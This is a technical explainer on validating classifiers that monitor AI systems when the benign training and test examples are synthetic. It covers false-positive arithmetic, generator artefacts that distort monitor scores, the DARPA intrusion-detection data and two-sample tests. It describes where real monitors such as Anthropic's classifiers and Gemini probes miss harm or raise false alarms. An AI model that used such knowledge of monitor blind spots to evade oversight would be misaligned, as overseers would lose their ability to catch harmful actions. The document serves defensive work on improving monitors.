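# Validating AI output monitors when the benign examples are synthetic

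## Monitors, thresholds and generated benign examples

A monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and scores its inputs, outputs, actions or activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to produce an answer). When a score passes a fixed threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Depending on the product, a flag may stop a response, send the case to a slower and more careful check, or queue it for a person to read.

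Almost everything people do with a widely used AI system is harmless, so a monitor is of little use unless it rarely flags harmless cases. Its developers can estimate how often it flags them only by running it on harmless, or benign, examples. Often these examples are synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them or a simulator produced them. Validating a monitor on synthetic examples means finding out whether the error rate measured on them holds for real users.

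### Three monitors

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a conversation classifier that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. After every token (a word or a piece of one) of a response, the classifier, a fine-tuned language model, estimates the probability that the whole response will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the response off. A second classifier scores the user's prompt. To produce training examples, a language model writes queries and answers for each category in a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

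An activation probe is much smaller. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at each token by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Gemini already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation.

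Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a user's machine. The monitor is a language model that checks the riskier commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. A quick first stage answers yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first one flagged. The wording of the monitor's instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determines how readily it blocks, and the first stage is told to "err on the side of blocking". On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. However, the full pipeline missed 17% of a set of real dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

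### Scores, error rates and notation

Write s(x) for the score of an example x and t for the operating threshold, so that the monitor flags x when s(x) > t. The examples come from three distributions. P0 is the real benign traffic, P1 is the harmful traffic, and Q0 is the synthetic reference: the distribution of benign examples that a generative model or a simulator produces as a stand-in for P0. (A reference distribution, more generally, is any distribution of benign examples against which developers train, calibrate or test a monitor.) The error rates follow:

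- The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful examples that the monitor flags: TPR(t) = P1(s(x) > t). Another name for it is recall.
- The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign examples that the monitor flags: FPR(t) = P0(s(x) > t).
- On generated data, developers measure Q0(s(x) > t) instead, and hope that it is close to the FPR.

A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the population it is tested on. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, 6.71% of benign security questions that experts had labelled, and 11.48% of synthetic multi-turn conversations about security that never turned malicious. A single FPR quoted for that probe implicitly assumes some mix of these populations.

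Lowering the threshold t catches more harmful outputs but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The AUC is a poor guide to deployment because most of the area can come from false positive rates too high to use. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1%, only the leftmost thousandth of the plot matters, and that strip can add at most 0.001 to the area. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends reading ROC curves only up to a tractable false positive rate.

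Two more quantities depend on how common harm is. The base rate, π, is the share of all traffic that is harmful. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

precision = (π × TPR) / flag rate

An operator can measure the flag rate on live traffic without labels. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer version of Anthropic's classifier over a month of real use. The flag rate includes correct flags, so it differs from the false positive rate, but the two are nearly equal when harm is very rare.

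### What a small error in the FPR costs

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%. The monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful exchanges but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 benign ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct.

Suppose the developers measured the 0.1% FPR on generated examples and the FPR on real traffic is 0.5%. The monitor still catches 8 harmful exchanges, but it also raises 5,000 false alarms. At five minutes a case, the review team needs about 52 people working eight-hour days, up from about 10. In the table, the traffic and the TPR are fixed and only the FPR varies.

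| FPR on real traffic | False alarms per day | Harmful exchanges caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |

Few operators would hire the extra 42 reviewers. Most would raise the threshold until the alarms fell back to 1,000, and the monitor would lose some of its 8 catches. The error in the benign data would therefore cause it to miss harmful outputs. The number missed depends on the shape of the ROC curve at its far left end.

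Computer security researchers have known this arithmetic for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector of computer break-ins. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces worked figures from the journal version of that paper, which assume a million log records a day, 20 of them belonging to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would already be ignoring the alarms. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

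Test sets make the fallacy easy to commit because they usually contain far more harm than real traffic. With the same TPR and FPR, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 0.8% on the service's own traffic. Harm can also be rarer than the example assumes. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level.

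### Why developers generate benign examples

Privacy is the first obstacle to using real traffic for everything, which would otherwise be the obvious choice because so much depends on the FPR. Sharma and colleagues collected their pool of benign training examples from outside contractors and kept production data out of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an analysis of real coding sessions, but only from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. People who opt in may well work differently from those who don't, so even a sample of real sessions may not represent P0.

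Labels also cost money, because it takes an expert to tell a legitimate security question from the first step of an attack. Kramár and colleagues had experts curate and label their hardest short benign prompts. A generated example is already labeled, because the developer asked for a harmless one, though the model may not have produced one. Developers can also generate as many benign requests close to the boundary as they like, whereas real traffic contains few of them. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out permitted categories was essential to limiting wrongful refusals, and they greatly expanded that part of the constitution to reduce false positives.

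Before a new kind of product launches, there is no record of ordinary people using it, so the developer has to guess what normal traffic will look like, and can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, after which the company paused access. That example concerns failures, but developers have the same difficulty predicting the model's normal behaviour, which a monitor should not flag.

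Finally, real traffic contains unlabelled harm. This hardly matters when 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, but it has a large effect once developers narrow the sample to a sensitive subject. If 1 in 1,000 chemistry conversations is harmful and a monitor catches 80% of those, its correct flags make up 0.08% of the sample. A developer who treats the whole sample as benign and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of it will get a real FPR of about 0.02%, and a much stricter threshold than intended. Generated examples avoid this problem, provided that none of them are harmful.

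### Simulators and learned generators

Synthetic examples come from two rather different sources. One is a hand-built simulator, which follows rules that people wrote. A physicist's simulation of particle collisions contains equations for the collisions and a model of the detector, and a simulated office for testing agents contains scripted users, files and permissions. A simulator's errors come from wrong or missing rules. Because the rules have names and parameters, an engineer can vary a doubtful parameter over its plausible range and measure how much the monitor's false positive rate changes.

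A learned generative model, such as a language model prompted to write ordinary user questions, gets its distribution from data. No parameter represents the share of users who write in fragments or paste in error messages. Developers can vary the prompt or the randomness of the sampling, but they have no reason to think that the resulting range of distributions includes the distribution of real user questions. The model does, however, produce far more varied text than any script could.

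Many data sets mix real and synthetic material. Kramár and colleagues made their very long benign prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens, by taking a real coding query, having Gemini name related code repositories, and using a fixed rule to place the repositories before or after the query.

### Training, threshold and test

Generated benign examples can enter a monitor's development in three places, and they do different damage in each.

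In training, the classifier learns whatever separates Q0 from P1. That may include generator artefacts, which are features that mark a text as machine-made but are unrelated to harm. If the classifier learns these artefacts, it makes ranking errors, scoring some real benign exchanges higher than real harmful ones. These errors lower the ROC curve on real traffic, and changing the threshold cannot correct them.

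A monitor can rank outputs well and still have the wrong threshold. If the developer picks t so that the monitor flags 0.1% of Q0, the same t might flag 0.5% of P0, or only 0.02%. The lower rate is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it. It occurs when the generated examples are harder than ordinary traffic, and it means that the monitor misses harm it could have caught at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Real data from the wrong source can mislead in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and on Anthropic's own traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so no single correction factor would have worked for both. This kind of error is easy to fix if the developer has some real traffic, because only t needs to change.

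Using generated benign examples in the final test doesn't change the monitor, but it distorts the false positive rate (FPR) that people use to decide whether to deploy it. If the reported FPR is too low, the operator finds out only after launch, while an FPR that is too high may keep a usable monitor from being deployed. The worst arrangement is to use the same generator for training, threshold setting and the final test, because a classifier that has learned the generator's patterns will pass a test that contains them.

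Sharma and colleagues trained largely on synthetic data and set thresholds on WildChat and OR-Bench, a set of model-written prompts that look harmful but aren't. They then measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, where the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic multi-turn conversations in training and in the final test, but not to choose the threshold. Their very long benign prompts appear only in the test, and the false positive rate they report for long inputs is based entirely on these constructed prompts.

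## What a classifier learns when the benign class is generated

The ranking errors that no change of threshold can correct come from what the training procedure rewards.

### The score and the generator's error

Developers usually train a monitor to output the probability that an example is harmful, and they penalise it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label (the cross-entropy loss). Take a training set that is half harmful and half synthetic benign. Among the training examples at a point x, the harmful share is P1(x) / (P1(x) + Q0(x)), and the average penalty there is lowest when the monitor outputs exactly that share. In log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, the ideal output is

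s(x) = log(P1(x) / Q0(x))

Unequal class sizes only add a constant to this score, which doesn't change the ranking. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a trained classifier comes close to the score.

The developer would rather have log(P1/P0). By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a monitor that flags the examples with the highest ratio P1/P0 catches as much harm as any monitor can at the same false positive rate. The two scores differ by a single term:

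log(P1/Q0) = log(P1/P0) + log(P0/Q0)

The last term is the generator's error, and it affects the score of every example. It is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the probability density of a text among real users' harmless messages divided by its density under the generator. When real users write a harmless message more often than the generator does, the term is positive and the monitor overestimates the harm. When the generator writes it more often, the term is negative. For example, if the generator favours polite, complete sentences, the monitor underestimates the harm of a politely worded request for help with a weapon.

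Some generator errors don't change how the classifier ranks examples. Suppose a developer generates borderline requests, so that Q0 is proportional to the square root of P0 × P1. The learned score is then half of log(P1/P0) plus a constant, which preserves the ranking, so only the threshold needs correcting. Errors that are unrelated to harm do change the ranking.

### An example with two features

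A hypothetical monitor uses only two yes/no features of a message. The first is whether the content is suspicious. The second is a format marker with no bearing on harm, such as whether the user typed everything in lower case. In this example, real people type this way half the time, whatever they are asking for, but the generator almost never does.

| Feature | Harmful | Real benign | Synthetic benign |
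|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious content | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Format marker | 50% | 50% | 1% |

If the two features are independent within each class, the learned score is the sum of one contribution from each feature. Suspicious content adds ln(0.60/0.02) = ln 30 = 3.4, and its absence subtracts 0.9. The marker adds ln(0.50/0.01) = ln 50 = 3.9, and its absence subtracts 0.7. On real data the marker's weight should be ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so the whole 3.9 comes from the generator's error.

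The artefact therefore outweighs the content. A harmless message in lower case scores 3.9 − 0.9 = 3.0, while a suspicious message with normal capitals scores 3.4 − 0.7 = 2.7. The table gives the results for three thresholds on the learned score and, in the last row, for a rule that uses only the content.

| What the monitor flags | TPR | FPR on synthetic benign | FPR on real benign |
|---|---|---|---|
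| Content and marker together (threshold 5) | 30% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Every message with the marker (threshold 2.9) | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Every message with either feature (threshold 0) | 80% | 3% | 51% |
| Every message with suspicious content | 60% | 2% | 2% |

A developer who aims for an FPR of 1% on the generated examples will choose the threshold of 2.9, which in effect uses the marker alone. After launch, the monitor flags half of harmless messages. With real benign data, the developer could see the mistake and raise the threshold to 5, but the monitor would then catch only 30% of harmful messages. No threshold on this score reproduces the content rule, which catches 60% at an FPR of 2%. The AUC falls from 0.89 on synthetic data to about 0.65 on real data, whereas content alone would have scored 0.79 on both.

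A single mild artefact may do no damage. If the generator used lower case in 10% of its messages, still only a fifth of the real rate, the marker's weight would drop to ln 5 = 1.6. Every message with suspicious content would then score higher than every message without it, and a threshold of 2 would reproduce the content rule exactly. But text has many features, and their contributions add up. Ten independent markers, each half as common in generated text as in real text, add 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 to the score of a message that has them all.

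### When one generator writes both classes

An obvious remedy is to generate the harmful examples too, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. Write Q1 for the distribution of generated harmful examples. The learned score becomes

log(Q1/Q0) = log(P1/P0) + log(Q1/P1) − log(Q0/P0)

If the generator distorts both classes in the same way, the last two terms cancel. In the example, a generator that used lower case in 1% of harmful messages and 1% of benign messages would give the marker a weight of ln 1 = 0, and the monitor would have an FPR of 2% on both synthetic and real data.

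The artefacts cancel only if both classes share them, but developers prompt the model differently for each class. A model may write more bluntly when inventing a criminal than when inventing a chemistry student. If 4% of the generated harmful messages and 1% of the generated benign ones carried the marker, the marker would regain a weight of ln 4 = 1.4. Formatting can separate the classes in the same way, as researchers have found with model-generated agent runs.

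Mixing sources can also reverse the artefact's effect. Suppose the developer pairs generated harmful messages, 1% of them in lower case, with real benign ones, half of them in lower case. The lower-case marker now has a weight of ln(0.01/0.50) = −3.9, so typing in lower case reduces a real attacker's score by more than the 3.4 that suspicious content adds. At a threshold of 2, the measured FPR is 1%, which is accurate because the benign data are real. The measured TPR is 59%, but against real attackers, half of whom use lower case, it is 30%. Replacing only the benign half of a synthetic training set with real traffic can therefore make a monitor worse at detecting attacks, and the developer would miss the change because the FPR improves.

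### Inputs that the generator never produces

Even when the artefacts cancel, the training data may contain nothing like some of the messages that real users send. For those messages, the score is log(0/0), so the training data do not determine it. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) examines what can be proved in that situation.

The analysis assumes that the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in synthetic and real data. This assumption fails for the two-feature monitor. In its balanced training set, a lower-case message has a 98% chance of being harmful, compared with 50% in a balanced set of real messages. The assumption is more plausible for whole texts, because the words mostly determine whether a request is harmful. It also makes it possible to analyse coverage separately from artefacts.

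Training on synthetic data works if the generator covers every kind of real input and the density ratio of real to synthetic inputs never exceeds some number M. The average error in the classifier's label probabilities is then at most M times as large on real inputs as on synthetic ones. The bound on excess error (error beyond the best possible classifier's) grows with the square root of M. For example, if real users send one kind of message 50 times as often as the generator writes it, and no other kind has a higher ratio, the bound on excess error is about seven times as large for real data as for synthetic data.

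The bound shrinks slowly as synthetic data is added. If the network can represent the true probabilities, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. If the density ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average over the synthetic data, halving it takes 256 times as many. Odunlami and colleagues therefore recommend using far more synthetic examples than would be used with real data. They add that developers can hardly ever verify that a generator covers all real inputs.

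When the generator misses part of the real inputs, the guarantee no longer holds. A sufficiently flexible family of networks then contains a model that is almost optimal on synthetic data but almost as wrong as possible on the missed inputs. Even infinite synthetic data could not rule this model out, because it differs from the best classifier only on inputs that the generator never produces. If the synthetic and real distributions do not overlap at all, the same applies to every real input, and the error on real data can approach 100% even when perfect classification is possible. A small, consistent difference is enough to separate the distributions completely, for example if every generated message ends with a full stop and no real message does.

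Closeness between the synthetic and real distributions does not guarantee that a classifier accurate on one will be accurate on the other, either. One common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the synthetic inputs lie at the even hundredths between 0 and 1 and the real inputs at the odd hundredths, the distance is 0.01. A classifier that changes its answer from each hundredth to the next can still be right on every synthetic input and wrong on every real one. The same failure is possible on a finer grid, which can make the distance arbitrarily small.

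A guarantee is possible again if the classifier cannot change its answer so abruptly. Odunlami and colleagues impose a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast a function can change per unit of distance, on both the model's score and the true log-odds. If the model correctly classifies a synthetic input with a score of 4, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit, the score keeps its sign within a radius of 2. The true log-odds also keep their sign within some radius, and within the smaller of the two radii the model agrees with the best possible classifier. The excess error on real data is then at most the probability that a real input falls outside all of these regions. Under similar conditions the Wasserstein distance becomes useful again, although a model that changes too slowly will fit the labels badly.

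This guarantee is of limited use for a monitor. The radii depend on the unknown true log-odds and shrink to zero as the score approaches the decision boundary, so the guarantee is weakest for borderline exchanges, whose scores largely determine the false positive rate. A bound on overall error is also too coarse. On traffic that is almost entirely benign, an excess error of 1% can mean a false positive rate of 1%, ten times a target of 0.1%.

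### How often the worst case happens

The theorems prove that bad models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Odunlami and colleagues first tested this with points in a plane, moving the synthetic points step by step away from the real ones. When they moved them across the decision boundary, one class gradually vanished from the training data and the error rose almost in a single jump. Near the jump, the best training runs still reached the lowest possible error, while the worst did no better than guessing. Moving the points along the boundary did much less harm, and the median error stayed well below that of guessing even after the two sets had stopped overlapping. A generator can thus miss much of the real variation with little harm if that variation is unrelated to the label, but a developer rarely knows which kind is missing.

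They then took 10,400 real ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a vision-language model caption each one, and gave the captions to four recent image generators. Three generators recreated the full set and the fourth made 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200. A classifier trained to tell real pictures from generated ones (a two-sample test) succeeded almost perfectly, though many of the generated pictures look photorealistic. This is evidence, but not proof, that the two distributions barely overlap.

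To build a worst case, Odunlami and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and real pictures with inverted labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones. A developer who tested it only on synthetic pictures would have approved it. They stress that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training, since they needed mislabelled real data to make one.

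Ordinary training gave much better results. Across 90 networks from 14 architectural families, all trained only on synthetic pictures, the synthetic and real errors rose and fell together for each generator, with an r² as high as 0.92 for the best one. Theory does not guarantee this, and why it happens remains an open question. The correlation can help a developer choose between candidate monitors. It is less useful for setting a false alarm budget, because two error rates can correlate strongly while one is many times the other. These were also average errors over whole test sets, whereas a monitor operates at extreme scores.

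### The DARPA intrusion detection evaluations

Simulated benign data has misled researchers in computer security. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared systems for detecting network break-ins, with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The laboratory could not record a real network for privacy reasons, so it simulated one at an Air Force base. Software generated the traffic of ordinary users, and staff launched attacks against a handful of machines. The laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* includes two weeks of traffic without attacks, for training systems that learn what normal traffic looks like. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, described the background traffic as realistic.

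*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) points out that false alarms come only from background traffic, so the evaluators needed to show that detectors raised about as many on simulated traffic as on real traffic. McHugh found no evidence in the published record that they had done so, or that they had run a pilot study. He also doubted that the volume of simulated traffic was realistic. The four days of data he examined averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. Since false alarms grow with traffic, the daily false alarm counts may have been far too low.

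McHugh also complained that he saw no sign in the simulation of what network engineers call "crud", the malformed and odd packets that faulty but innocent software sends all the time. A detector can easily mistake these packets for attacks. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) later compared the simulation with traffic from a university server. Fragmented packets made up 0.45% of the real traffic and none of the simulated traffic. A rule that flagged every fragment would have had an FPR of zero in the simulation and at least 0.45% on that server.

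Mahoney and Chan then built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks a single byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any other value. The version that used the third byte of the sender's address detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

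To see how such a detector would perform on a real network, they mixed the university traffic into both the training and test data.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected | Simulated traffic: false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected | Mixed traffic: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Connection options, fourth byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 255 |
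| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

The address byte worked in the simulation because the same few visitors kept coming back. The attack-free weeks contain only 29 client addresses, whereas the university server received connections from 24,924, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. Unknown visitors are normal on a public web server. In terms of the formula, P0 was large where Q0 was zero, so the detector treated every new visitor as an attacker. Once real traffic had filled in the missing values, there were no unseen values left for the detector to flag.

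The "time to live" byte is a counter that drops by one at each router a packet passes. In the simulation, attack packets arrived with a value one lower than background packets. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background on different physical machines. So although the laboratory simulated both classes, each carried artefacts of its own equipment, and these did not cancel out.

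The university traffic is an imperfect stand-in for P0. It came from one server behind a firewall, about three years after the simulation, and Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand. Their counts do not measure how far the simulation was from a real Air Force base. The strongest evidence against the simulation hardly depends on that server, though. A one-byte rule matched the best detectors of its day, which should not happen on any fair test. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the simulated data was still in wide use despite its known artefacts, and they found another, extreme variation over time.

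### Recent network studies

Several studies from 2026 seem to support the opposite conclusion. In each, a generative model trained on an existing data set of network traffic produces synthetic records of both benign traffic and attacks. A classifier is then trained on the synthetic records and tested on held-out records from the original data set.

Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification*, trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to recognise normal traffic and 43 kinds of attack. Training on synthetic records gave a precision of about 95.6%, against 95.9% for real ones. Records from three generators resembled the real ones closely enough that a second random forest could only partly distinguish them, with an AUC of about 0.64. These synthetic records were also closer to the training records than to the test records,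 which suggests some copying. A fourth generator, designed to protect privacy, avoided the copying, but the second forest distinguished its records from real ones perfectly, and a classifier trained on them had a precision of 0.18%.

Patel, Garg and Cherukuri (2026), in *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, report 93.1% accuracy after training on synthetic data, compared with 99.8% after training on real data. They labelled records with an algorithm set to mark the most unusual 10% as anomalous, so a classifier that called everything normal would score about 90%. They also made about 30% of their synthetic normal traffic by adding a little noise to real records. The 93.1% is therefore weak evidence that training on synthetic data works.

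*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) compares classifiers trained on synthetic and real data, and the results vary widely between data sets. When synthetic data replaced real data in training, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged here over the two classes, fell from 0.97 to 0.96 on CICIDS2017, a popular collection of labelled traffic. It fell from 0.98 to 0.52 on UNSW-NB15 and from 0.96 to 0.24 on Kitsune. The paper's precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 16% on UNSW-NB15 and from about 3% to 94% on Kitsune. The UNSW-NB15 classifier trained on synthetic data caught only 20% of attacks, so it did little better than flagging traffic at random.

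Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features, which is 78 in CICIDS2017, 45 in UNSW-NB15 and 7 in Kitsune. They suggest that synthetic training needs at least 30 numeric features, but the three data sets differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish such a rule. The paper also names one generator in its methods and a different one in its discussion of the failures, so the generator may be part of the explanation.

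The success on CICIDS2017 has a further weakness. Vela and Pellicer call its contents real-world traffic, but Patel and colleagues say its creators built attack data sets in "controlled simulation environments". Testbeds are common in this field because of privacy, which also led the Lincoln Laboratory to use one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Network Traffic Generation* (Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that privacy rules restrict the collection and sharing of traffic, and that researchers can usually get realistic message contents only from instrumented devices, trusted relay points or testbeds. If the benign traffic in CICIDS2017 did come from a testbed, the score of 0.96 measures how well one generator imitated the output of another. The DARPA data failed in the move from a testbed to a working network, which the CICIDS2017 result does not test.

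## Measuring the gap between generated and real benign data

A developer who has collected some real benign traffic can measure how well a generator imitates it with a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. Classical versions such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, work well only when each example is a single number. For anything as complicated as a conversation, the developer can train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones.

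### The classifier two-sample test

Friedman introduced the idea in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure and its statistical properties. To test a generator of benign examples, a developer would:

1. Take equal numbers of real benign examples (from P0) and generated ones (from Q0), and label each example by its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
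3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the null distribution, meaning the accuracies that chance would produce if P0 and Q0 were identical.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab test the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. If they are, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 10,000 held-out examples, the accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and anything above 50.8% is significant at the 5% level.

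This calculation assumes that the examples are independent, but examples from real traffic rarely are. One user may contribute fifty conversations, and one prompt may produce a thousand generated ones. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review of generators for physics, describes a more general method called the permutation test. The developer randomly reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" many times, recomputes the accuracy each time, and counts how often it reaches the observed value. Each user's conversations should stay together, both when the developer reassigns labels and when they split the data. Otherwise the classifier can succeed on the held-out set by recognising users from the training set.

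### What a passing result allows

A generator can pass this test and still give a badly wrong FPR. The relevant quantity is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares that two distributions assign to any set of examples:

TV(P0, Q0) = max over all sets A of |P0(A) − Q0(A)|

The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated benign data is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. The examples that a monitor flags are one such set, so its false positive rate (FPR) on real traffic can differ from its FPR on generated data by up to TV. The best possible classifier for telling real examples from generated ones, tested on equal numbers of each, has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. If that accuracy is 50.5%, TV is 1%, and a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% on generated data could have an FPR as high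 as 1.1% on real traffic.

Suppose a generator imitates 99% of real traffic perfectly but never produces the other 1%, which consists of pasted error logs. If the monitor flags 0.1% of the synthetic examples but every error log, its false positive rate on real traffic will be about 1.1%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that means about 11,000 false alarms instead of the expected 1,000.

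The table shows how many held-out examples a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, using Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The measured FPR is 0.1% throughout.

| Best possible accuracy | Total variation distance | Highest possible real FPR | Held-out examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 10.1% | 620 |
| 51% | 2% | 2.1% | 15,500 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 1.1% | 62,000 |
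| 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.2 million |

These numbers are optimistic, because they leave out the training set and assume that the trained classifier is the best possible one. A weaker classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. For example, an accuracy of 60% on a large held-out set implies a distance of at least 20%, but an accuracy of 50% may just mean that the developer chose a poor classifier. Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* that they know of no consistent way to estimate the total variation distance from finite samples.

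A developer who only wants to know the FPR can count false alarms, which takes much less data. Half of the 62,000 examples in the third row are real. If the monitor flagged 31 of those 31,000, the 95% confidence interval for its FPR would be about 0.07% to 0.14%. The two-sample test is more useful for finding out what the generator gets wrong, which a count of false alarms doesn't show.

Whether a generator passes also depends heavily on the sample size. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso et al., 2025) uses the New Physics Learning Machine, a test physicists first developed to look for unknown phenomena in collider data. The test trains a classifier to estimate the density ratio between a sample and a larger reference set, then combines the estimates into a single likelihood-ratio statistic. The paper obtains the null distribution by repeating the whole procedure on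 fresh samples from the reference distribution.

They applied the test to samples of different sizes from a single generator, which had been trained on 500,000 points from a known four-dimensional distribution. With 5,000 generated points, the median result was 0.4 standard deviations, which is well within chance. It rose to 1.9 with 10,000 points, 3.7 with 20,000, and 5.9 with 40,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. As Diefenbacher and colleagues point out, any test will eventually reject an imperfect generator if the sample is large enough, so the aim should be to find how large the errors are and where they lie.

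Cappelli and colleagues also reversed the test, using the generator as the reference and testing real points against it. With 40,000 points, the result fell from 5.9 to 4.1. They attribute the difference to the generator putting some probability where there are no real data, which is easier to detect when generated points are tested against a real reference. For a monitor's false alarms, however, real messages that the generator never writes are the greater danger. The reversed test checks for these, and it is more practical because the generator can supply the large reference set.

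### Locating the error

The classifier also gives a density ratio for every example. If C(x) is the probability it assigns to x being real, and it has learned its task well from equal samples, then

w(x) = P0(x)/Q0(x) = C(x)/(1 − C(x))

If the real and generated samples differ in size, the developer only needs to multiply the ratio by a known constant, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes. With ten times as many generated examples as real ones, that constant is ten. Physicists call w(x) a weight. If the samples are equal in size and C(x) is 0.98, the weight is 49, meaning that real users write such a message about 49 times as often as the generator does.

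The logarithm of this weight, here ln 49 = 3.9, is the error that the generator introduces into the score of a monitor trained on Q0. Real messages with very large weights are therefore likely to cause false alarms, and a developer can read them to find many of the generator's omissions.

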